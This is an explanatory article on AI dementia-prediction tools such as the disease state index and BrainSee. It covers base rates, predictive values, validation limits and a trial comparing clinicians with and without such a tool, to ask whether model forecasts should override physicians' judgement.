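# Should AI predictions of neurodegenerative disease override a physician's judgement?

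## Predicting neurodegenerative disease, and what overriding a physician could mean

Neurodegenerative diseases are disorders in which nerve cells gradually stop working and die. They include Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, dementia with Lewy bodies and frontotemporal dementia. Each affects different nerve cells first, which determines whether the earliest problems are with memory, movement, language or behaviour. All of them get worse over time, and none has a cure. Many lead to dementia, a loss of memory and other mental abilities severe enough to interfere with daily life. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Imaging Dementia* (Aljuhani, Ashraf and Edison, 2024) reports that about 57 million people had dementia in 2019 and cites a projection of about 153 million by 2050. Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of dementia in people aged 65 and over.

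Software can now estimate who will develop dementia, sometimes years ahead. It uses test scores, brain scans, blood results or medical records to assign the patient a risk or a category. If the result differs from the judgement of the physician who examined the patient, somebody has to decide which to act on.

Most patients don't face this conflict yet. Breithaupt, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Review of Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Use in Alzheimer's Disease*, found many tools available but none used routinely in dementia care. They write that clinics want help because more than half of dementia diagnoses in primary care come only at a moderate or advanced stage, and they cite a projection that the average wait for a dementia specialist in the United States will pass 40 months by 2027.

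### From first damage to dementia

Damage to the brain builds up slowly and can become extensive before anyone notices, because the surviving cells and connections compensate for the lost ones until too few remain. In Alzheimer's disease, the protein amyloid forms plaques between cells and the protein tau forms tangles inside them. According to the most widely accepted account, the amyloid cascade hypothesis of 1992, amyloid triggers the changes in tau, which lead to cell loss and then dementia. Doctors can detect amyloid before symptoms begin. However, Cochrane's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer's drugs show no clinically meaningful effect*, which presents a review of the drugs that target amyloid, notes that the protein's role in the progress of the disease remains uncertain. Aljuhani and colleagues describe an algorithm that identified Alzheimer's disease from brain scans taken, on average, more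 than six years before the final diagnosis.

Clinicians divide the progression to dementia into stages, according to what the person notices and what tests show. In subjective cognitive decline (SCD), a person notices worsening memory or thinking, but test results are normal. *Dementia risk estimation in persons at risk and the predictive turn* (Gerards, Baumeister and colleagues, 2025) sets out the criteria for a study of people with SCD. The complaint must be persistent and unrelated to an acute event, and test scores must be normal for the person's age, gender and education. The study excludes people if a psychiatric illness, a medicine or substance abuse could explain their complaint, but it allows mild depressive symptoms.

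People with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) show a deficit on tests but remain largely independent in daily life. Doctors call it amnestic MCI when memory is affected. Dementia begins when the impairment takes away that independence. Some people with MCI progress to dementia and many do not, so a forecast is most useful at this stage.

Progression means moving to a more severe stage within a stated time, and people have to choose the cut-offs between stages. One common scale, the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes, runs from 0 to 18 points, with higher scores for worse function. For a study of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, Eisai and Biogen's *New Five-Year Lecanemab Data from Clarity AD Study Long-Term Extension* (2026) gives the ranges as 0.5 to 4 for mild cognitive impairment and 4.5 to 9 for mild dementia. Under these cut-offs, a patient whose score rises from 4 to 4.5 has progressed,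 while one whose score rises from 1 to 4 has not, despite declining far more. A model trained to predict progression learns to predict whether a patient will cross a cut-off like this.

### Detecting, diagnosing and predicting

People often use "predicting Alzheimer's" for three different jobs.

Detecting pathology means finding out whether the disease process is in the brain now. A PET scan can show amyloid plaques using a radioactive tracer, and newer blood tests measure p-tau217, a form of tau that tracks these plaques. Eli Lilly's *Lilly to present Alzheimer's disease diagnostic and therapeutic research at AAIC 2026* (2026) reports that these blood tests confirmed pathology nearly as well as PET, even in people without impairment, though neither test is yet indicated for such people.

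Diagnosis in the ordinary sense means naming the cause of a patient's present symptoms. The physician wants to know whether they come from Alzheimer's disease, Lewy bodies, small strokes, depression or something else. Aljuhani and colleagues describe networks that sort scans into Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia and normal ageing.

Predicting decline means estimating whether a person will be worse by a given date. In one example from the same review, a network identified which patients with MCI would develop Alzheimer's disease within one to three years.

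Success at one job doesn't imply success at the others. A blood test may detect amyloid very well without showing whether a 70-year-old will have dementia at 75 or die at 90 with a good memory. The International Working Group, whose 2024 criteria Gerards and colleagues follow, therefore treats people with positive tests and normal cognition as at risk rather than diagnosing them with Alzheimer's disease. Gerards and colleagues also warn that patients may mistake a risk for a diagnosis when they hear their results. People can easily make the same mistake with a model, since one scan can be used for all three jobs and the output may be a single word such as "Alzheimer's".

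### What depends on a prediction

Two drugs, lecanemab (sold as Leqembi) and donanemab (Kisunla), have made timing matter more. Both are antibodies that help to clear amyloid from the brain. They have slowed the progression of Alzheimer's disease in trials, but they don't cure it or bring cognition back to normal, according to WashU Medicine's *Blood proteins reveal effects of Alzheimer's drug* (2026). The FDA, the US drug regulator, tells doctors to start lecanemab when a patient has MCI or mild dementia. The Alzheimer's Association, a US charity, says a test must also confirm raised amyloid.

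So a forecast does not by itself qualify anyone for treatment. A patient with MCI and confirmed amyloid meets the main conditions even if a model predicts ten stable years, while a healthy person does not meet them, however high their risk score. But a forecast can change how urgently a physician acts. El Español's *678 días esperando los nuevos fármacos contra el alzhéimer* (2026) observed that patients waiting in Spain who qualify in July may no longer qualify by September. Only an estimated 2.5% of people with Alzheimer's disease there would be candidates. A physician who expects a patient to remain stable may reasonably put off the amyloid test, but if the physician is wrong, the patient may no longer qualify by the time the test is done.

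How much she would lose by missing it is in dispute. The Cochrane review of April 2026 pooled 17 trials with 20,342 participants. HealthDay's *Amyloid-Beta-Targeted MAbs Have Little Impact in MCI, Mild Alzheimer Disease Dementia* (2026) reports that the drugs moved the average patient's score on the 18-point scale by 0.12 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely patients' scores spread. The reviewers judged this too small to matter. Newsmax's *Alzheimer's Drugs Provide No Meaningful Benefit* (2026) reports that Eisai, which makes lecanemab, and the Alzheimer's Association objected that the review mixed failed drugs with approved ones. The objection has some force, because an average over nine antibodies, several of which never reached the market, is a poor guide to the effects of lecanemab and donanemab.

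Lecanemab's makers, Eisai and Biogen, report that 61.9% of patients on the drug moved to the next stage of disease within five years, against 77.5% in a separate observational cohort. This comparison is limited because there was no placebo group over that period, and the 351 patients who took the drug for all five years may differ from those who stopped. The harms are clearer. Scans showed brain swelling in 13.5% of patients during their first year on lecanemab, compared with 1.7% of the placebo group over 18 months.

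Access in late 2026 depends on the country. Lecanemab is approved in 53 countries and regions, but Spain's health ministry kept both drugs out of public funding in October, according to Redacción Médica's *Sanidad mantiene su rechazo a financiar los fármacos para el alzhéimer* (2026). In Britain, the body that advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to pay for had turned both drugs down, and the makers were still negotiating with it in July, according to Marshall's *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs* (2026). The NHS still did not routinely fund them in early November, if BriefTea's *David Cameron Demands NHS Ends Dementia Drug Block*, a short digest of a newspaper report, is right.

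Entry to a drug trial may matter more to a patient in one of those countries. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) describes interim results for diranersen, an experimental drug that targets tau, in people with early-stage disease. After 96 weeks, those on the most promising dose had declined 38% less than those who had started on placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on an 18-point scale. Other trials enrol people before they have symptoms. Lecanemab's makers are running one in people with normal cognition and raised amyloid, and donanemab's maker has a similar trial. In September, Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026) described the donanemab trial as still testing whether early detection can delay decline.

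A forecast can also inform decisions that don't depend on a drug. The clinic can use it to decide how soon to see the patient again. It can prompt her to settle her finances or choose where to live while she can still do so easily, and it may persuade her to exercise or treat her blood pressure. Gerards and colleagues cite an estimate that tackling modifiable risk factors could prevent up to 45% of dementia cases, though that estimate applies to whole populations and is of little use for predicting how much one person in her seventies could gain. They also note that current advice is against routine biomarker testing of people without symptoms, because the tests predict too poorly and no drug is approved for that group.

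### A patient and her forecast

A hypothetical 72-year-old woman with amnestic MCI attends a memory clinic where 30 in 100 such patients develop dementia within five years. A model flags her as likely to progress. Her neurologist expects her to remain stable because she is depressed and sleeps badly, and either could explain her low scores.

Part of this disagreement is about diagnosis. The neurologist bases a forecast on an explanation of the patient's present scores. If low mood and poor sleep are the cause, treating them should help, and no disease is pushing her towards dementia. The model's forecast may be based only on a resemblance between her data and those of earlier patients who declined, without any explanation. Both could be partly right, since a person can be depressed and have Alzheimer's disease.

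Judging the flag requires knowing how often such flags are correct, which several measures describe. Each compares the prediction with a reference standard, the later diagnosis or biological finding that counts as the truth. Here the reference standard would be a diagnosis of dementia within five years.

The base rate is the share of comparable patients who progress, regardless of their test results. In this clinic it is 30%. Sensitivity is the share of progressors whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-progressors whom it clears. As an illustration, if both were 80%, then among 100 patients like her the model would flag 24 of the 30 who will progress and 14 of the 70 who won't.

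A flagged patient wants to know how likely they are to progress. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who progress, here 24 of 38, or 63%. Negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who do not progress, here 56 of 62, or 90%. Both depend on the base rate. In a general practice where only 10 in 100 patients progress, the same model flags 8 future progressors and 18 other people, so the positive predictive value drops to 31% and most flags are false alarms.

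A model is calibrated when its stated risks match the observed rates, so about 30 in 100 of the patients given a 30% risk should progress. Calibration doesn't measure how well the model separates patients who will progress from those who won't. If 30% of this clinic's patients progress, a model that gave every one of them a 30% risk would be perfectly calibrated but of no use to the neurologist.

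### Four ways for a model to override a physician

To override a judgement is to replace it with another when making a decision. A physician can also override a model, as when a neurologist sets the model's flag aside. People who ask whether a model should override the physician may mean any of four arrangements.

In the mildest case, the model changes the physician's estimate. The neurologist sees the flag, reconsiders the depression and decides that progression is more likely than it had seemed. This is hard to call overriding if the neurologist has weighed the flag against everything else, as doctors do with a colleague's opinion or a laboratory result. It comes closer to overriding when the neurologist defers to the model, adopting its answer only because the model gave it, with no means of confirming it. The two cases look alike from the outside because the same physician signs the same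 note.

A model can also set the default. The clinic's system might book an amyloid test and a six-month review for every patient the model flags unless the neurologist cancels them. The neurologist can still overrule the model, but cancelling takes time and may require giving reasons, and the system treats no response as agreement even when the neurologist was too busy to respond.

Under the third arrangement, a rule triggers or blocks an action based on the model's output. A health service might pay for the amyloid test only if the model has flagged the patient. Our neurologist's doubts would then make no difference, nor would a colleague's worries about a patient the model had cleared. Medicine already uses rules like this. *Lecanemab-irmb (Leqembi)*, a policy from the US insurer Aetna, makes cover for the drug depend on conditions that include the patient's age and current stage of disease.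 A forecast would be a new kind of condition, because nobody can check whether it is correct when the decision is made.

Finally, the model may be used with no physician involved. Software could search medical records and write to the patient directly, or invite her to a trial. Strictly speaking, this would not replace a physician's judgement, because nobody would have asked for one. The depression and the bad nights would affect the prediction only if somebody had recorded them in a form the model uses.

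If a model were right more often than neurologists, that would be a good reason for a neurologist to take its predictions seriously. A rule requiring neurologists to follow those predictions would need further justification, because it would also apply when the neurologist knows something about the patient that isn't in the model's input.

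## What a prediction model calculates and what its score means

A prediction model compares a new patient with earlier patients whose diagnosis or later course is on record, and expresses the result as a number. How much weight a physician should give that number depends on who the earlier patients were, what the developers measured and how the model combines the measurements. The disease state index (DSI) is simple enough to calculate by hand, while BrainSee is an FDA-authorised commercial product. Neither score is the patient's chance of developing dementia, although both look like it.

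### The disease state index

*Impact of a clinical decision support tool on prediction of progression* (Bruun, Frederiksen and colleagues, 2019) describes how the DSI works in PredictND, a decision tool the researchers tested in four European memory clinics. The DSI's developers trained it on people with an established diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease and on controls. It can use age, cognitive test scores, spinal fluid proteins, variants of the APOE gene (one of which raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease) and brain scan measurements.

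The calculation begins with a single measurement. Call the patient's result x, and use x as a cut-off to sort the training group: anyone with a worse result counts as an Alzheimer's patient and everyone else as a control. This rule makes two kinds of mistake. The false negative rate, FN(x), is the share of the Alzheimer's patients whom the rule counts as controls. The false positive rate, FP(x), is the share of the controls whom it counts as Alzheimer's patients. The patient's "fitness" on this measurement is then

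fitness = FN(x) / (FN(x) + FP(x))

If the patient remembers so few words that most of the Alzheimer's patients did better, a cut-off at her score would miss most of them and wrongly flag almost no controls, so her fitness is close to 1. Despite the name, a high fitness points towards Alzheimer's. An excellent memory score gives a fitness close to 0.

Some measurements separate the two groups better than others, so each gets a weight, called its relevance:

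relevance = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Here the two rates describe how well the measurement tells the Alzheimer's patients in the training data from the controls. A perfect measurement has a relevance of 1 and a useless one has a relevance of 0. The DSI is the average fitness, weighted by relevance:

DSI = Σ(relevance × fitness) / Σ(relevance)

Σ means "add up over all the measurements". The table below applies the formula to invented figures for the 72-year-old woman at the memory clinic. The hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease.

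| Measurement | FN(x) | FP(x) | Fitness | Sensitivity | Specificity | Relevance | Relevance × fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words recalled after a delay | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.4875 |
| Volume of the hippocampus | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.2000 |
| Time taken to join numbered dots | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.1500 |
| Sum | | | | | | 1.40 | 0.8375 |

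Her DSI is 0.8375 / 1.40, or about 0.60. PredictND predicts progression at a DSI of 0.5 or above, so it would flag her, mostly because of her poor recall.

Her score of 0.60 measures how closely her results resemble those of people who already have Alzheimer's disease. It does not mean that she has a 60% chance of dementia. Cremers, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Global Cognitive Decline in the General Population*, point out that the formula treats the two training groups as equal in size, because it uses error rates and not numbers of people. Her score would be 0.60 both in a clinic where 30 in 100 patients progress and in one where 3 in 100 do.

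Three patients from the PredictND study illustrate how scores compare with outcomes. A 46-year-old man with a family history of early dementia scored 0.06, and his condition was still stable after 18 months. A 74-year-old man with amnestic MCI scored 0.78 and had Alzheimer's dementia a year later. A 76-year-old woman scored 0.51, about as uncertain as the index can be. She still had MCI when the study stopped following her after two years, but a doctor diagnosed Alzheimer's dementia at a three-year visit. Whether a prediction of progression was right for her therefore depends on the length of follow-up.

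The DSI also works when some results are missing, because it averages whichever ones are available. This is useful in a clinic, where few patients have every test, but a missing test can change the score even though the patient's brain is the same. If the woman in the example had no brain scan, her score would rise from 0.60 to 0.71. If she had the scan but no recall test, it would fall to 0.47 and she would no longer be flagged. The developers also sort the measurements into groups, such as scans and cognitive tests, and the DSI averages within each group first. Cremers and colleagues note that a different grouping gives a different final score.

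### BrainSee

The FDA authorised Darmiyan's BrainSee in January 2024. According to the agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *BrainSee*, the software is for people aged 55 to 95 already diagnosed with amnestic MCI. The physician uploads an ordinary MRI scan and enters the patient's age, sex and scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination (a short test of memory and thinking) and the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes. The software measures brain tissue volumes on the scan and combines them with the other data into a score from 0 to 100. The summary does not give the formula, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation, although they can repeat the DSI's.

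Darmiyan argues for its product on the grounds that finding amyloid doesn't establish whether a patient will decline. In a company statement, Darmiyan (2025) said that roughly 40% of amyloid-positive patients with amnestic MCI stay stable for at least five years or return to normal. Figures from an Amsterdam memory clinic are compatible with this. De Vries, Farkas and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparison of Brain Age With Standard MRI Assessment for Dementia Risk Stratification* that 90 of 238 patients with MCI and amyloid had not developed dementia by their last visit. However, half of the clinic's MCI patients had less than three years of follow-up, and more of them will have progressed since.

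The FDA describes BrainSee's output as a similarity score. It shows how a patient's data compare with those of two reference groups of people with amnestic MCI, one that developed Alzheimer's dementia within five years and one that did not. A score above 50 means that the patient's data look more like the first group's, a score below 50 means that they look more like the second's, and a score near 50 means that they look like both.

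A BrainSee score gives a patient's probability of dementia only if it is calibrated. Alzforum's *FDA Approves BrainSee, AI Software That Purportedly Predicts AD*, a specialist news report, states that a score of 70 indicates a 70 percent chance of dementia within five years. The FDA's summary reports how well the cut-off of 50 sorts patients, but gives no progression rates for individual scores. The agency also makes the score easy to read as a probability by defining this kind of software as producing an output "indicative of the likelihood" of progression.

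Some physicians also misunderstood the product. Darmiyan watched 15 clinicians use the software on simulated cases. All had training in caring for adults with cognitive impairment, and most completed all eight critical tasks. But in three errors, the user misunderstood either what the output meant or which patients the device was for. The test was small, and clinicians who know they are being watched probably read instructions more carefully than they would in a busy clinic.

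The FDA authorised BrainSee's output as advice for physicians, who still make the decisions. It placed the software in a new device class, "prognostic assessment software of mild cognitive impairment" (21 CFR 882.1454). The label of any device in this class must state that the device is not a stand-alone diagnostic or prognostic tool and that physicians should interpret its output alongside the patient's history, medicines and other illnesses. BrainSee's own indications add that nobody should base management decisions solely on its results.

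Patients must receive an explanation of the output and of the risks if it is wrong. According to the label, these risks include stress and unnecessary treatment after a false alarm, and false reassurance and late planning after a missed case. But the submission contained no specific information on patients' views of the device.

In June 2026, *TPLC*, the FDA's database page for this class of device, still listed only BrainSee. *AI-based staging, causal hypothesis and progression of subjects at risk of Alzheimer's disease* describes TRACE4AD, an Italian software product that also combines MRI with cognitive tests and leaves the final decision to clinicians.

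### The validation study

Darmiyan tested BrainSee on the past records of 198 patients from 27 North American sites. Within five years, 118 of them had developed Alzheimer's dementia and 80 had not. BrainSee flagged 86 of the 118 who developed dementia, a sensitivity of 73%. It wrongly flagged 3 of the 80 who did not, a specificity of 96%.

Estimates from small samples are uncertain, and a 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values. The interval was 92% to 100% for specificity and 65% to 81% for sensitivity, so the lower end for sensitivity fell below the study's target of 70%. The FDA accepted this because patients with MCI whom the software misses will probably have further check-ups anyway, and because the developers had tuned the software to avoid false alarms even though it would then miss more progressors.

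The analysis excluded more patients than it included. Another 209 met the entry criteria, but their outcome was unknown, mostly because they had not completed five years of follow-up. Leaving them out probably raised the share of progressors, because a patient who developed dementia in the first year could be counted at once, while one who stayed well had to keep attending for five years to count as a non-progressor.

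About 90% of the patients were white. Only seven were Black, and four of those did not progress, too few to estimate how often the software raises false alarms among them. The FDA named this as a limitation and required a further study after the product went on sale. The study is to include Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, people with less education or with other illnesses, and people in community clinics. It should also track what happens to patients who receive a wrong result.

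In May 2025 Darmiyan announced that the FDA had approved the plan for this seven-year study. The announcement gave no results. A physician using BrainSee in 2026 still relies mainly on data from the 198 patients.

### The same flag at a lower base rate

In the validation study described in the FDA's summary, 86 of the 89 flagged patients progressed, a positive predictive value of 97%. Because 60% of all patients in the study progressed, this value doesn't apply to clinics where a smaller percentage do.

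The table shows the results BrainSee would give for 1,000 patients if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The last row uses 92.1%, the lower end of the interval for specificity.

| Share who progress within five years | Progressors flagged | Others flagged | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, as in the study | 434 | 15 | 97% | 71% |
| 30% | 219 | 26 | 89% | 89% |
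| 15% | 109 | 32 | 77% | 95% |
| 15%, with lower specificity | 109 | 67 | 62% | 95% |

At the woman's memory clinic, where 30 in 100 patients progress to dementia, 89 of every 100 patients flagged by BrainSee would do so (a predictive value of 89%). Her neurologist should take a flag seriously. In a practice where 15 in 100 progress, between 23 and 38 of every 100 flagged patients would not develop dementia in the period. A physician who treated the flag as certain would prepare these patients for dementia too.

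Rates this low are realistic. In three research cohorts of people with MCI, 17%, 39% and 42% developed dementia over a typical follow-up of two to three years, according to figures in *Individualized prediction of clinical progression to dementia using plasma biomarkers*. Outside clinics, many people with MCI get better. In the Japanese town of Hisayama, 31% returned to normal cognition within five years, according to *Short-term and long-term reversion rates to normal cognition and their contributing factors*. Earlier pooled analyses cited in *Longitudinal Patterns and Predictors of Cognitive Impairment Classification Stability* found that 25–30% returned to normal in community studies and 8–14% in clinics. Memory clinic patients tend to be more impaired to begin with. Darmiyan promotes BrainSee for use in primary care, where patients may be more like the people of Hisayama than those in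 BrainSee's validation study.

A report that calls a patient "high risk" also needs to give a period, because more patients progress as time passes. De Vries and colleagues estimated "brain age" from MRI scans and looked for the cut-off that best separated people who later developed dementia from those who didn't. Among patients with MCI, the positive predictive value of the same cut-off rose from 20% at two years to 91% at ten, while the negative predictive value fell from 89% to 28%.

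A low score from BrainSee needs the same care. Kaveh Vejdani of Darmiyan told Alzforum that BrainSee could serve as an initial screening test, after which patients with a low probability could concentrate on other explanations for their problems. But 32 of the 109 patients (29%) whom BrainSee cleared in the validation study developed dementia within five years. The developers chose to avoid false alarms, which makes the software less suitable for ruling out dementia. In a group where 15% of patients develop dementia, only 5% of those cleared would do so, but that figure is low mostly because 85% of the whole group would stay free of dementia.

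Even the correct predictive value, 89%, is an average over all patients who score above 50, so it is the same for someone who scores 52 and someone who scores 98. The patient who scores 52 is almost certainly at lower risk, but the published figures don't show by how much.

### What the score adds to a shrunken hippocampus

Nick Fox, a dementia researcher at University College London, suggested to Alzforum that BrainSee's prediction might be based mainly on shrinkage of the hippocampus. Researchers have known for decades that this shrinkage predicts progression from amnestic MCI to Alzheimer's dementia. If Fox is right, the prediction reflects something the neurologist can already see on the scan, and treating it as independent evidence would count the same shrinkage twice.

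Darmiyan replied with a comparison in 409 patients with amnestic MCI. Hippocampal volume alone had a sensitivity of 65.0% and a specificity of 78.2%, while BrainSee had a sensitivity of 84.3% and a specificity of 81.6%. The average of sensitivity and specificity was about 11 percentage points higher for BrainSee.

This doesn't fully answer the question, because BrainSee also had the patients' age, sex and cognitive test scores. A fairer comparison would be with a simple formula that uses the same information plus hippocampal volume. A commenter from Stanford University made this point under the article, guessing that hippocampal volume and the two test scores together would perform nearly as well as BrainSee. The commenter also worried that some of BrainSee's advantage might come from overtraining, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data that don't recur elsewhere. Darmiyan's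 published comparison doesn't test either suggestion.

Evidence from other software suggests that a program may add only modest information once a patient has MCI. In the Amsterdam study, radiologists had already rated shrinkage by eye as part of routine care. The researchers measured how well different combinations of data ranked patients by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For patients with MCI, age, sex and a short cognitive test scored 0.59. Adding the visual ratings raised this to 0.63, and adding one program's estimate of brain age left it there. A second program's estimate was still linked to progression after the researchers adjusted for the visual ratings, so software can detect something radiologists miss. The first program helped slightly more in people with SCD, whose scans usually look normal for their age, raising the score from 0.77 to 0.79.

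BrainSee may do better than either brain-age program, since its developers trained it to predict dementia rather than age. To test this, researchers would have to give physicians the scan, the test scores and a standard measurement of the hippocampus, and see whether adding the BrainSee score improves their predictions.

### Why a good model can fail for one patient

Models often do worse on patients from somewhere new. The review *Diagnostic and prognostic multimodal prediction models in Alzheimer's disease* found that performance fell in eight of the eleven studies that tested a model on outside data and reported how the results compared. Researchers built the plasma model in Amsterdam from blood proteins and other data. It ranked patients well in one outside cohort, scoring 0.77 on the same scale from chance to perfect, but scored only 0.56 in another, barely better than chance. The base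 rate doesn't explain this, because the cohort where the model failed had a progression rate of 42%, close to Amsterdam's 39%, while the one where it worked had a rate of 17%. The patients in the failed test were, however, typically about ten years older than those in Amsterdam.

Many developers have used data from the same large research project, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). Many of the studies covered by *Limited generalizability and high risk of bias in multivariable models*, a systematic review of models for progression from MCI to dementia, used it. ADNI's volunteers are mostly Western and highly educated, and *Prediction of multi-stage Alzheimer's disease progression* warns that cut-offs derived from them may not suit patients in ordinary clinics. People with more schooling tend to do better on cognitive tests, so the same low score can mean a larger decline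 in a retired teacher than in someone who left school at 12.

A model may also lose its advantage when it is applied to a different population. Cremers and colleagues applied the DSI to 2,542 people from a Rotterdam suburb, with an average age of 61 and no dementia or MCI, to predict which 5% would decline fastest. They gave it hundreds of scan measurements along with cognitive tests, blood pressure, genes and walking patterns. Using all of these data, it gave a person who declined fast a higher score than one who didn't 77% of the time, compared with 78% for age alone. Many of the scan measurements reflected the effects of age.

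Equipment can also affect a result. De Vries and colleagues used images from eight MRI scanners and found that the scanner biased the estimates of brain age. Estimated brain age was still linked to dementia overall, but a patient close to a cut-off could fall above or below it depending on which scanner was used.

A model can also fail when a patient has a disease its developers did not have in mind. BrainSee's validation study had only two possible outcomes, Alzheimer's dementia or continuing amnestic MCI, with no category for someone who developed dementia with Lewy bodies or dementia from small strokes. Such patients are common. In the PredictND study, 24 of the 68 people who developed dementia had a diagnosis other than Alzheimer's disease alone. *The predictive power of neuropsychological measures in MCI*, a hospital study of 349 patients with MCI, found that only 41% of those who progressed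 to dementia developed Alzheimer's disease. A low score for resemblance to Alzheimer's patients could falsely reassure people who are developing another dementia. One version of the DSI, described in *Selection of memory clinic patients for CSF biomarker assessment*, reduces the problem by also comparing the patient with people who have frontotemporal or vascular dementia, but it has no group for dementia with Lewy bodies.

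Missing information can make a score less reliable, even when the patient resembles the people the model was developed on. Researchers who test models on new populations often lack some of the original measurements. Only 17 of the 36 studies in *Discriminative performance of externally validated dementia risk prediction models* tested a model with all its variables. In the clinic, the missing information may be something the model was never designed to use.

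The woman with amnestic MCI is in this position. The inputs the FDA lists for BrainSee include no measure of mood or sleep, and the validation study did not exclude patients for depression. But the label warns physicians not to use the device when they doubt that the inputs are reliable, which covers a patient whose test scores may reflect her depression. Her neurologist could treat the depression, repeat the tests a few months later and run the software on the new scores.

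## How models and physicians compare at the same prediction

Researchers need forecasts from both a model and physicians for the same patients, and must wait for the outcome, to learn whether the model predicts dementia better. Most studies test only the model. *AI-based staging, causal hypothesis and progression of subjects at risk* (Aresta, Nemni and colleagues, 2025) tested two-year forecasts by the Italian program TRACE4AD on 341 people and reported a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 82%. A neurologist who disagrees with the program can't tell from these figures whether neurologists would have done worse on the same people.

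### The PredictND trial

Bruun and colleagues (2019) tested PredictND, the decision tool that calculates the DSI, and also asked clinicians for their own forecasts. They recruited patients at four European memory clinics between March 2015 and June 2016 and analysed 429 people with an average age of 67, of whom 230 had SCD and 199 had MCI. They excluded anyone with a major psychiatric disorder, which would rule out some patients with depression.

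One clinician assessed each patient in the usual way, using the medical history, an examination, cognitive tests, blood tests and an MRI scan. About a third of the patients also had a spinal fluid test. The clinician then recorded the diagnosis they expected at follow-up and their confidence in it, from 0 to 100%. Later the same clinician reviewed the same information and made a second forecast, this time with PredictND's display, which shows the DSI and a coloured chart of how much each result contributed to it. Half of the second assessments took place within 28 days of the first, but a quarter took place about four months or more afterwards.

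Eight clinicians took part after basic training with the tool. Follow-up lasted 1.7 years on average, and the clinician who made the new diagnosis did not know the earlier forecasts. In total, 84 people progressed, 21 from SCD to MCI or dementia and 63 from MCI to dementia.

The clinicians were correct for 76% of patients before they saw the tool and 77% afterwards. The tool alone was correct for 79%. The clinicians' gain was 0.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 3.9).

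After seeing the tool's output, the clinicians changed their forecasts for 56 patients. Of these changes, 29 were right and 27 were wrong, so they nearly cancelled out. One of the 27 was for the 76-year-old woman with a DSI of 0.51. Her clinician first expected her to stay stable, then predicted Alzheimer's dementia after seeing the tool's output. She was diagnosed with dementia only after the study had stopped following her, so the change counted as wrong. With longer follow-up, some of the other changes would probably also switch from wrong to right, or from right to wrong.

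Clinicians' confidence rose by an average of 4 points with the tool. Part of this rise was reasonable, because their average confidence without it was about 65%, lower than the share of forecasts they got right. But a rise in confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. For 106 patients, the clinician's confidence went up a level, for example from low to moderate, and 78% of those forecasts were correct, the same percentage as when confidence stayed at the same level. A drop in confidence was more informative, since only 25 of those 38 forecasts (66%) were correct.

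The trial had no comparison group of clinicians who reassessed patients without the DSI. Second thoughts or fading memories of the patient, more than the DSI, may therefore explain some of the changes.

### Why accuracy is a poor measure of a forecast

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. A clinician who predicted that nobody in the trial would progress would have been right about 345 of the 429 patients, or 80%. That is more accurate than the tool alone, or the clinicians with or without it. But the prediction would be useless, because it would never identify a patient who was going to get worse.

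The rule scores well because most patients stay stable over 1.7 years, and each of them counts as a correct prediction. Accuracy also gives equal weight to missing a patient who progresses and raising a false alarm, which few patients or physicians would accept. The table below shows the two mistakes separately, with counts calculated from the percentages that Bruun and colleagues report.

| Patients | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with the tool | Tool alone | "Nobody progresses" |
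|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 429 (84 progressed) | 56 found, 73 false alarms, 76% accurate | 50 found, 65 false alarms, 77% accurate | 53 found, 60 false alarms, 79% accurate | 0 found, 0 false alarms, 80% accurate |
| 230 with SCD (21 progressed) | 14 found, 27 false alarms, 85% accurate | 14 found, 26 false alarms, 86% accurate | 7 found, 8 false alarms, 90% accurate | 0 found, 0 false alarms, 91% accurate |
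| 199 with MCI (63 progressed) | 42 found, 46 false alarms, 66% accurate | 36 found, 39 false alarms, 67% accurate | 46 found, 52 false alarms, 65% accurate | 0 found, 0 false alarms, 68% accurate |

The results for patients with SCD show that accuracy can be misleading. The tool was correct for 90% of them and the unaided clinicians for 85%, a statistically significant difference. Yet the tool missed 14 of the 21 people who progressed, twice as many as the clinicians did. It was more accurate overall because it flagged very few people. A physician who deferred to it because of its higher accuracy would have falsely reassured seven more patients and raised 19 fewer false alarms. That trade-off might be good or bad, but the accuracy figures don't show it.

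Bruun and colleagues attribute the tool's under-prediction of progression to its training on Alzheimer's patients and controls. Many people with MCI score below the 0.5 cut-off, as controls do, so that cut-off is too high for detecting progression from SCD to MCI. A lower one would have identified more of the people who progressed but also produced more false positives.

For patients with MCI, who have the most use for a forecast, the tool had no advantage. It found four more progressors than the unaided clinicians but raised six more false alarms. When the clinicians used it, they found six fewer progressors and raised seven fewer false alarms than they had on their own.

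Averaging sensitivity and specificity avoids this problem, because predicting that no patient will progress then scores only 50%. On this measure, the clinicians alone and the tool alone each scored 73% across the whole trial, while the clinicians using the tool scored 70%.

Sensitivity reported alone can be just as misleading. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, a 2026 review, describes an early test in which chatbots read transcripts of 71 people describing a picture. Google's Bard correctly identified 89% of the people with Alzheimer's disease, but it also labelled about 60% of the people with normal cognition as having the disease. Its overall accuracy was 54%.

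### Patients with very high or very low scores

The tool did better when its score, the DSI, was close to 0 or 1. Bruun and colleagues separately analysed the 203 patients with a DSI of at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. The sensitivities they reported imply that 18 of these patients progressed. Subtracting this group from the whole trial gives the results for the other patients.

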